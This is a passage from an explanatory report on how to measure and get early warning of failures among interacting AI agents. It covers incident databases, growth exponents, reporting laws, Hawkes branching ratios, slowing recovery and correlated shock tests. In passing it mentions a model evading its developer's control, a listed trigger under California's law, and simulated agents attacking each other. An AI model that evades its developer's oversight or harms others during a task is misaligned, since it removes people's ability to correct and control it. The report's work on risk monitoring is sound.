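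The totals can also change after publication. The OECD replaced its older classification method with language models in November 2024 and has been relabelling earlier entries. In mid-September 2026, its monitor listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards, but the OECD's page listed about 17,048 two days later. Merging duplicates or reclassifying old entries could explain the drop of almost 600. A difference between an old total and a new one may therefore reflect a change in method.

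The kinds of harm in the records have also changed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative attributes 57% of incidents in 2025 to malicious actors, compared with 35% across all years. Over the whole period, more than three quarters of the malicious incidents were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. TIME reports that malicious uses have risen eightfold since 2022. Scams such as voice cloning do real harm, but a rise in them is very little evidence about whether agents interact safely.

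Finally, most harm never reaches a database, according to the NIST presentation. A survey by Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey avoids relying on the press by asking organizations about their own incidents. The share reporting any incident stayed at 8% in 2024 and 2025. Among those organizations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, and the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. The remaining answers, which would include any organizations with more than five, fell from 28% to 21%, so the average number of incidents may have risen much less than the first two changes suggest.

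### From a count to a rate

Even a perfect count of incidents would have to be compared with exposure, such as the number of interactions between agents. Suppose incidents rise from 100 to 180 while interactions rise from 1 million to 3 million. The count rises 80%, but the rate falls 40%, from 100 to 60 incidents per million interactions.

A growth exponent combines the two changes in one number. If incidents grow in proportion to exposure raised to the power b, then

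b = ln(growth factor of incidents) / ln(growth factor of exposure).

In the example, the exponent b is ln(1.8)/ln(3), or about 0.54. An exponent of 1 would mean that incidents grow in proportion to exposure. The stronger reading of Manheim's prediction, in which the failure rate rises, requires an exponent above 1. If the exponent is between 0 and 1, total incidents still rise with exposure, but incidents per interaction fall.

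The answer depends on how researchers define exposure. Suppose the number of agents in the example rose only from 1,000 to 1,500, and each agent interacted more often. The exponent relative to the number of agents is ln(1.8)/ln(1.5), or about 1.45, so incidents grew faster than the number of agents but more slowly than interactions. Someone judging whether a single transaction is safe needs the exponent for interactions, while a regulator who knows only how many agents firms plan to deploy needs the exponent for agents.

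Incomplete records can reverse the result. If the database recorded 30% of incidents at the start but only 15% later, the true number rose from about 333 to 1,200. The exponent per interaction is then about 1.17, so each interaction became more dangerous even though the recorded rate fell.

Small numbers also make trends hard to detect. If incidents occur independently, chance alone gives the exponent of 0.54 a 95% range of roughly 0.31 to 0.76 with 100 and 180 incidents. With 5 and 9 incidents, the range is about −0.5 to 1.5, so the rate could be falling or rising. A new category for interaction failures would probably start with numbers that small, so it might take several years to show a trend.

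### How much do agents interact?

No public figure measures how often agents interact across the economy. The available substitutes measure something nearby.

The AI Agent Index, a project by academic researchers, documents the design and safety practices of well-known agents. Its first edition covered 67 systems, and the early 2026 edition covered 30. The number fell because the researchers changed their selection rules, not because agents became rarer. The index helps show what agents can do, but it doesn't measure how much people use them.

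Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, reported that visits by AI systems fetching a page for a user grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. This is closer to a measure of activity, but one task can require hundreds of page visits, and the website visited is usually not an agent. Cloudflare may also miss agents that use an ordinary browser, because their visits can look like a person's.

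Developers know much more about what their agents do. In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of about a million actions its models had taken with software tools. Nearly half were in software engineering, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Figures like these could help estimate how severe failures might be, but they cover only one company's customers. They also show how agents' actions are divided among tasks, not how many actions agents take in total. And developers often can't tell whether an action is directed at another agent.

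Registrations are an even weaker guide, because one person can register many agents, as happened on Moltbook.

Combining the existing figures would not show how failures between agents grow with AI use. The recorded incidents were mostly scams and other malicious uses, while the AI page visits were mostly assistants looking things up. If incidents grew 1.55 times in 2025 and visits grew 15 times, the exponent would be about 0.16, but that low figure would not be evidence that failures between agents grow slowly.

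A better measure would come from places where both sides are known to be agents, such as a marketplace that records every deal between them. Each year, its operator could divide the number of failed or disputed deals by the total number of deals, using the same definitions throughout. The resulting rate would cover only one marketplace, but the failures and the total would come from the same set of deals.

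### What firms must report

New laws could supply better data because they don't depend on journalists noticing a problem. The table gives the position in late 2026.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that supply the system | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days | In practice, from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
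| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Model developers | Serious incidents | Since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| UK financial regulators' rules | Banks, other regulated firms and market infrastructure | Reliance on important outside suppliers | From 18 March 2027 |

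The European rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them. The rules will not cover most shop-pricing and share-trading programs even after 2027, because the law's list of high-risk uses does not include those activities.

Interaction failures are more likely to be recorded if firms must report harm to which their systems only contributed. European law comes closest to requiring this, because its definition of a serious incident includes harm that a system causes indirectly. But a supplier has to report only after it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and it may never look for a link if its agent behaved as intended.

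California's law also covers some harm that a model contributes to. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk that a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done something on a short list, such as helping to make a weapon or evading its developer's control. A market disruption caused by two agents that each did their jobs properly would probably not qualify. New York's final law follows California's closely. From 2027, California must publish a yearly summary of the reports it receives, but the threshold is so high that the summaries may contain too few cases to show a trend.

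The British rules should show the Bank of England how many firms rely on the same supplier, but not how agents from different firms affect one another.

None of these laws appears to require a firm to identify the other automated systems involved in a failure. If two firms' agents disrupt each other and both firms file a report, a regulator could record two separate faults and never discover the interaction. And if each firm assumes the other caused the problem, it might go unreported.

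Better reports would need more technical detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep logs of what an agent did, documentation of the system and information about the tools it used. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee wants to be able to trace which agent acted, for whom and with what permissions. This information would help most if investigators could get it from every firm involved. AWS could reconstruct the collision between its two programs because it owned both. If competing companies had owned them, an investigator would have needed both sets of logs, with timestamps accurate enough to show which program acted first.

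## Which signals could warn of a large failure in advance?

A useful warning signal must change early enough before a large failure for people to act. It must also produce few false alarms, or people will learn to ignore it. For each candidate signal, it helps to ask what it measures, which failure mechanism it tracks, what its latest reading is and how it could mislead.

### How much activity the market causes by itself

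The branching ratio, the average number of further events that each event triggers, is a candidate because a cascade can keep growing once the ratio exceeds one. When investigators can't see what caused each event, they can estimate the ratio from the timing of events alone by fitting a Hawkes process. The statistician Alan Hawkes introduced this model in 1971, and seismologists use it for earthquakes and their aftershocks.

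In a market, an event is usually a change in the mid-price, which lies halfway between the highest price any buyer offers and the lowest price any seller will accept. The model assumes that outside events, such as reactions to news, arrive at a steady background rate μ. Every event then raises the rate of further events for a while:

rate now = μ + the sum, over all past events, of (n/τ) × e^(−time since the event/τ)

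Here n is the branching ratio, and τ sets how quickly an event's influence fades. Suppose μ is 0.3 events a second, n is 0.7 and τ is 10 seconds. One price change raises the rate by 0.07 events a second, and this increase fades to about 0.026 events a second after ten seconds. Over time, the price change directly triggers 0.7 extra events on average. Those trigger others in turn, so the market averages 0.3/(1 − 0.7), or one event a second. News causes 30% of the events and earlier events cause the rest, so n is also the share of activity that the market generates itself.

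The model separates independent events from triggered ones by how events bunch together. Independent events at a steady rate fall at random times, while triggered events tend to follow closely behind others. A computer tries many combinations of μ, n and τ and keeps the one that makes the observed times most likely. The model does not include news, so news or anything else that makes events bunch together can look like triggering.

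Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, applied this model to 24 million mid-price changes in the E-mini, the futures contract in which the 2010 flash crash began. They estimated n in windows of 10 to 30 minutes from January 1998 to August 2010. The average was about 0.3 until mid-2000, reached 0.6 in 2002 and stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. They linked the rise to the spread of algorithmic trading. To check that the rise didn't just reflect busier markets, they moved each day's price changes to random times, and the high values of n disappeared.

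*Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, 2013) disputed the trend. It studied the same contract from 1998 to 2011, but used two-month periods and let the influence of a price change fade much more slowly. Its estimate of n was close to 1 throughout.

Hardiman and colleagues attributed the difference to the short windows, which miss any influence that lasts longer. Suppose the true ratio is always 1, but traders react faster every year. If 30% of the triggered events fall inside the window in 1998 and 75% do in 2010, the short-window estimate rises from about 0.3 to about 0.75. They tested this explanation on simulated data in which they fixed the ratio at 1 and changed only the speed of the fastest reactions. Applying the 2012 method to these data, they got a ratio below 1 that rose steadily, much like the published one.

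So an indicator can show a trend even when the system is no closer to its tipping point. The trend was still informative, since Hardiman and colleagues agree that short-term feedback had increased. For a crash that lasts minutes, short-term feedback may matter more than total feedback.

Filimonov and Sornette (2013) replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* that the value near 1 could be an error. They simulated events that never triggered one another, with a background rate that changed from time to time. The true ratio was 0, but the estimate was about 1. A longer window therefore captures more of the slow influence, but it also includes more changes in background activity, which can inflate the estimate.

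*Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* (2026) reports that the argument has continued for more than a decade. It explains that a finite record gives a much better estimate of short-term behaviour than of the total ratio.

The raw data can also mislead. *Event definition and the branching ratio* (Lee, 2026) examines the combined price feed of American exchanges for eight heavily traded shares in 2016 and 2017. If the best buying offer rises from $20.00 to $20.01 and the best selling offer from $20.01 to $20.02, the two updates often come from different exchanges and reach the feed about half a millisecond apart. The feed then shows the midpoint between the offers rising twice, by half a cent each time, and a Hawkes model treats the second rise as a consequence of the first.

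About half of the recorded changes came from brief states like this one. Removing them lowered the median branching ratio from 0.72 to 0.54. Counting only events triggered within one second reduced the ratio from 0.63 to 0.20. An exchange that upgraded its equipment might therefore shift the indicator even if traders behaved as before. Lee recommends reporting the number of events triggered within one second and within ten, because the data determine these figures better than they determine the total.

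Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, studied more than a year of newer data on another American futures contract and found strong clustering, close to the critical value of 1. His measure differs from the earlier ones because he counted the data packets the exchange sent out, which mostly carry ordinary quotes and need not involve a price change. None of these measurements distinguishes AI agents from other traders.

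### An alarm before the flash crash?

Filimonov and Sornette also suggested that the ratio could help predict flash crashes. On 6 May 2010, it rose from its earlier average of 0.72 to 0.95 at the worst moment of the crash. By about 2:30 pm, two minutes before the mutual fund's program started selling, it had already passed its 95th percentile. On 27 April, share prices had fallen by a similar amount after a downgrade of Greek debt, but the ratio had stayed normal. This fits the idea that news caused the April fall and feedback caused much of the May crash.

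This threshold would set off far too many false alarms, though. With a reading every five minutes, a trading day has about 80 readings, and about four of them would normally be in the top 5%. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but might be crossed too late, because the whole crash took minutes.

Averages can also hide short bursts in which each event triggers more than one other. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, simulated a system whose ratio was 0.65 except during a brief episode at 1.35. The true average was 0.79, but the standard method typically gave 0.96. A regulator would conclude from that estimate that the ratio was always close to 1, when it was well below 1 except during the one episode that exceeded it.

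He proposes a method for finding such episodes and dating their start and end. Its power depends on how far the ratio exceeds 1, multiplied by the square root of the number of events that could have triggered others. Detecting a ratio of 1.1 therefore takes about 16 times as many events as detecting 1.4, so the method finds mild episodes late or not at all. In the 2015 outbreak of the disease MERS in South Korea, it could have detected the collapse in transmission a few days before a standard indicator did. That is encouraging, but recognising the end of an outbreak is easier than predicting its start.

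If one AI agent's message causes another to act, a log can record the link, and anyone with the logs can count triggered events instead of guessing. On Moltbook, for example, each comment drew about 0.06 further comments on average. This wouldn't work for agents that affect each other only through prices, because nothing in the logs would connect them.

### Slower recovery from small shocks

A system close to a tipping point often takes longer to recover from small disturbances. The earlier robotaxi queue example shows why. Suppose the remote workers, who can answer 20 requests a minute, have a backlog of 100. If 15 new requests arrive each minute, the workers clear the backlog in 20 minutes. At 19 new requests a minute they need 100 minutes, at 19.8 they need more than eight hours, and at 20 they never clear it. A manager who had never seen gridlock could notice that small backlogs were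 lasting longer and conclude that the limit was near.

This signal tracks the kind of instability that May studied in ecosystems, where a network loses its tendency to return to balance. Often nobody can observe a single recovery from start to finish, so researchers look for slow recovery in a system's ordinary ups and downs. The simplest model is:

deviation tomorrow = a × deviation today + a new random shock

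Here a is the share of a disturbance that remains after one day. In this model, a equals the autocorrelation, the correlation between one day's value and the next day's. The variance is 1/(1 − a²) times the variance of the daily shocks, because old shocks persist while new ones arrive. As the system approaches the tipping point, a approaches 1, so the autocorrelation and variance both rise. The daily shocks in the table have a standard deviation of 1.

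| Autocorrelation (a) | Share of a disturbance left after five days | Standard deviation of the system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 1.2 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 7.1 |

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) brought the evidence together and argued that the same signals might appear in systems as different as lakes, the climate and financial markets. If so, regulators could watch for trouble even in networks of agents that nobody fully understands.

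But some systems give the opposite signal. In the earlier example of home batteries that charge at one of two hours, 10,000 agents leave half of any imbalance for the next night, so a is 0.5. With 20,000 agents, a is 0. With 38,000, the agents overshoot and turn an imbalance of 100 MW into one of 90 MW in the other direction, so a is −0.9. At 40,000, the swings stop shrinking. The autocorrelation therefore falls from 0.5 to −1 as the grid approaches the tipping point, and someone waiting for it to rise would think the grid was becoming safer. The variance falls until there are 20,000 agents and only then starts to rise, which gives a warning.

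To study false alarms, Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012). Some collapsed anyway by chance. Among those that collapsed, the usual warning signals appeared more often than they should have, because chance had pushed these systems steadily away from balance, which looks much like slow recovery. Researchers who study only famous collapses face the same problem. It also affects the flash-crash reading of 0.95, because Filimonov and Sornette chose that day knowing there had been a crash. A fairer test would calculate the ratio for every trading day and count how many alarms came before a crash.

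Kéfi, Scheffer and their co-authors showed in 2013 that genuine warning signals can also precede changes that aren't catastrophic.

Watching for slowing recovery can also miss a collapse. Boettiger and Hastings argued that a system may give no warning if a chance event triggers the collapse. San Francisco's power cut was such an event for Waymo. Requests for help surged within minutes, regardless of how quickly staff had cleared earlier backlogs. Slowing recovery also would not reveal Manheim's threshold, where each extra agent improves the result by the same amount until the total passes the limit.

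*Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with several interacting variables, the usual signals may appear only very close to the tipping point. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports a test of the method on honey bee colonies, with the result stated in its title. Short records also make a rise in autocorrelation hard to detect. With 100 daily observations, an autocorrelation of 0.90 has a margin of error of almost 0.09, so it's hard to distinguish from 0.95.

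In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried the idea on a simulated community of AI agents running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each agent chose a factory to work in and had to consume resources every day to survive. Agents could also send messages, give resources away or attack each other. In some runs, the researchers instructed half of the agents to reject a particular value, such as benevolence.

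The researchers measured the autocorrelation of population size in runs that did not collapse. They also estimated a safety margin, the distance between the stable population and the level below which the community tends to die out.

| Value that half the agents rejected | Autocorrelation | Safety margin (agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.993 | 5.4 |
| Power | 0.989 | 11.2 |
| None | 0.985 | 19.0 |
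| Tradition | 0.958 | 21.4 |

The order matches the theory's prediction that recovery is slower where the margin is smaller. But both columns come from the same experiments, so they aren't independent evidence. The experiment also compares different communities rather than following one as it approaches collapse, so it doesn't test advance warning. To test that, researchers could make resources slowly scarcer in some communities and not in others, then check whether autocorrelation rises only in the first group and how many days before collapse the rise begins. Zhang and colleagues describe their use of tipping points as an empirical diagnosis, not a proof, and warn that the thresholds depend on the model.

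### Giving many agents the same shock

Agents can also fail together simply because they react alike. The branching ratio and the speed of recovery may both look normal beforehand, so it is more direct to give many agents the same shock in a simulation and compare what they do. A useful test could work like this:

1. Collect agents as firms actually run them, with the same models, instructions, tools and loss limits.
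2. Write a shock, such as a report that a large bank has failed, and a calm version of the same scenario.
3. Run every agent many times on both versions, because a language model can answer differently each time.
4. Subtract the value of the agents' purchases from the value of their sales, and divide by the value of all their trades.
5. Lower the price accordingly and let the agents decide again, to see whether the first sales cause more.

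In the earlier example of 100 funds, if each fund trades the same amount, the result of the fourth step is 0 when 50 sell and 50 buy, and 0.8 when 90 sell and 10 buy. This is a better measure than agreement alone, because if all 100 recognise the report as false and do nothing, they agree perfectly but cause no harm.

Agents can differ on ordinary days and still act alike in a crisis, so a test under normal conditions can miss the danger. Suppose ten trading agents follow different strategies, but each must sell if it loses 7%. On a quiet day, five might buy and five sell. After prices fall 8%, all ten might have to sell. On a scale where 0 means an even split and 1 means every agent does the same thing, the group would score 0 on the quiet day and 1 in the crash if all ten sold.

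Ross, So and colleagues gave language models 64 trading scenarios. The variances they reported imply a correlation of about 0.48 between the models' responses, excluding corrections of a wrong price. This is the closest thing to a measurement of a warning signal, but each model answered separately, so it is weak evidence of what would happen once the first sales had moved the price.

Such a test can reveal only the weaknesses that its scenarios cover. If a shared blind spot affects one scenario in a hundred, a set of 64 random scenarios has a 53% chance of missing it. A 95% chance of including an affected scenario would require about 300. The results also go out of date when a developer updates its model or a firm changes its instructions. If firms know the scenarios in advance, they may prepare their agents for the test and not for the next crisis.

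Regulators are moving toward testing for such failures, though there is no official measurement yet. Parliament's Treasury Committee wants AI-specific stress tests. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) agreed that stress tests are valuable and said that the Bank of England was working to include AI scenarios in its cyber and operational tests. The Bank could also use Project Logos, its simulations of herding, to explore how to design agents' goals to take account of public policy.

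One firm can't run the full test, because it doesn't have its rivals' agents. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members from banks, technology companies and universities discussing this problem. The members noted that correlated errors can build up slowly across firms and may become visible only when somebody compares the firms. They proposed that supervisors ask whether the wider system can observe, test and contain agents' behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses agents safely. They also favoured wargames, in which people simulate a crisis to find out what could go wrong, over forecasting particular outcomes. These are the members' views and not the Bank's policy.

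### Near misses

Near misses are useful warning signs because they happen more often than disasters. If one near miss in 100 becomes a disaster, a field with 200 near misses a year has about two disasters. A count of 200 has a margin of error of about 14%, so a 50% rise would stand out within a year or two. The same rise in disasters, from two to three, could easily be chance.

Near misses can warn of a large failure if organizations share them, as aviation learned from a crash. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for telling other airlines. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of such events. NASA doesn't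 punish pilots, and those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator.

For AI agents, near misses would include a runaway loop stopped by a price cap or an unauthorized transfer blocked by a bank's check. Near-miss reports can be used to track almost any failure mechanism, provided they describe what nearly happened and which safeguard stopped it. At the June 2026 meeting of the Bank's consortium, one suggestion was a more standard format for AI incident reports, so that firms could learn from each other's failures.

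Like the incident counts, this one can rise just because people report a larger share of events. Automatic records partly avoid this problem. For example, grid measurements show the sudden losses of data-centre demand in Virginia whether or not anyone reports them. The loss in 2026 was about two and a half times as large as the one in 2024, which is a clearer warning than most incident counts provide.

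### Exposure, detection and shared faults

The share of transactions with an agent on both sides measures exposure to multi-agent failures, and it can grow faster than the share of agents. If 10% of buyers and 10% of sellers use agents and everyone trades at random, agents meet in 1% of deals. If both shares rise to 30%, agents meet in 9%. A rise means there are more opportunities for failure, but not necessarily that each deal is more dangerous. The measured share will be too low if agents pose as people, or if a platform verifies that accounts are genuine without knowing who or what operates them.

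Detection time, the time from the start of a failure until a person notices it, affects how far a runaway process can go, so it indicates severity more than frequency. It is most informative when compared with how fast the failure grows. The two Amazon sellers' prices doubled about every three days, so if nobody noticed for seven weeks, they had time to double about 17 times. A flash crash needs a response within seconds, so detecting it after even one minute would be too late.

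Better monitoring can raise the average detection time by uncovering old failures that had been missed. Suppose a regulator knows of nine failures, each noticed after one day, and new software finds a tenth that has been running for 700 days. The average rises from 1 day to about 71. Planting harmless test failures and measuring how long people take to find them would be a better method, since the starting time is known and none of the failures are missing from the average.

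The number of firms hit by one fault measures how far they depend on the same model, supplier or rule. The largest fault of the year matters more than the average, because an average over many small faults can hide one that stops half the banks. The largest fault on record will tend to grow as years pass even if the risk stays the same, so regulators should compare periods of equal length. They should also weight firms by size, since a fault at one payment network could do more harm than a fault at 50 small shops.

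Regulators can map who depends on whom before anything fails, and this map is a useful substitute for this count. The other counts have no such substitute. The coming British reports on important suppliers should fill in part of the map. The Treasury can also place suppliers under direct oversight as "critical third parties", but according to Breeden it had not designated any by April 2026. Even a complete map would leave out rules that firms share without knowing it, such as the three-dip limit in Virginia's data centres.

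For most of these indicators, no single organisation has enough data to measure more than its own systems. The table lists the best available measurement for each indicator.

| Indicator | What a rise would mean | Latest reading | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching ratio of market events | Events trigger more events, or traders react faster | Median of 0.54 for eight American shares in 2016–17, after cleaning (Lee); not measured for AI agents alone | Exchanges and firms that buy their data |
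| Autocorrelation, as a sign of slow recovery | The system may be closer to a tipping point | 0.958 to 0.993 in simulated communities (Zhang and colleagues) | Operators of markets, networks and platforms |
| Net sales by agents after the same shock | More agents would sell together in a crisis | Not measured; a related test implies a correlation of about 0.48 (Ross and colleagues) | Firms that run agents, and model developers |
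| Near misses | More danger, or more willingness to report it | Individual cases only, such as the 3,800 MW loss in Virginia in July 2026 | Firms and grid operators |
| Share of transactions with an agent on both sides | More opportunities for agents to fail together | No public figure for the whole economy | Marketplaces, exchanges and payment companies |
| Time from onset to human detection | Failures can grow larger, or people are finding older ones | Individual cases only, such as about seven weeks for the Amazon book | Firms that can reconstruct the start from their logs |
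| Number of firms hit by one fault | Firms depend more on the same suppliers or rules | Individual cases only, such as 60 to 70 data centres in July 2024 | Suppliers, and regulators that collect firms' reports |
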